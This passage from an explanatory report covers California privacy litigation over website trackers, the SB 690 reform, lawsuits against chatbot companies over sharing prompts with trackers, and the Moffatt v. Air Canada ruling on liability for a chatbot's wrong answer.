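Other lawsuits concern third-party trackers. Many relied on a different part of the Act, section 638.51, which restricts pen registers, originally devices that recorded the numbers a telephone dialled but not what anyone said. Plaintiffs argued that a tracker that collects a visitor's network address does much the same thing. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that one family business that installs solar panels was sued for more than $35,000 over its website.

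On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 690, which ends private lawsuits under that section over websites and apps. It takes effect in 2027 and also applies to pending claims, but only those in lawsuits filed since the start of 2025, according to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026). *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total number of pending claims at nearly 4,000. Meta, Google and Amazon backed the bill. Opponents such as the American Civil Liberties Union warned that it would shield large technology companies and leave enforcement to an attorney general with too few resources.

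An early draft would have exempted tracking for a "commercial business purpose" more broadly. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) stresses that the final version does not make the tracking legal, and that people can still sue over the contents of their communications. The skin-care shop now faces less risk of a private lawsuit over a tracker that collects only network addresses, but the same risk as before over a session replay tool that copies the eczema message.

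Pan and colleagues expect plaintiffs to rewrite their pen register claims as section 631 claims, which are harder to plead, though some can succeed at the first stage. In November 2026, a federal judge let a wiretap claim proceed against a laser hair removal chain that had allegedly shared customers' health information with Google, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*. Winning money for a large group is even harder. *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* (Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen, 2026) describes substantial obstacles to combining many visitors' claims into a class action, though the plaintiffs in *Torres* did so before they lost.

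Chatbot companies face lawsuits over trackers on their own sites too. Perplexity users sued in spring 2026 over Meta's tracker, and a ChatGPT user has accused OpenAI of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. Traffic studies had recorded similar transfers. In August, OpenAI asked a federal judge in southern California to dismiss the ChatGPT case, arguing that the user had consented. OpenAI says its terms and privacy policy expressly tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

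A shop would find this defence harder to use because visitors can often type into its chat box without agreeing to anything, while ChatGPT's account holders accept OpenAI's terms when they sign up. In an earlier appeal in *Javier*, the Ninth Circuit held that accepting a privacy policy at the end of a form did not cover what the software had already recorded. Breyer later added that agreeing to give information to a website does not mean agreeing to give it to the website's vendor. A shop that relies on consent therefore needs to mention the vendor before customers start typing.

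### Who answers for a wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns what a chatbot tells visitors, whereas the wiretap cases concern what visitors type. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page on the site that ruled out applying after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

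Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

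The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It did not consider whether an outside vendor should share the cost. If the skin-care shop's assistant wrongly told a customer that the eczema cream was safe around the eyes, the same reasoning would make the shop liable to the customer. The shop's contract with its vendor would determine whether it could recover the money.
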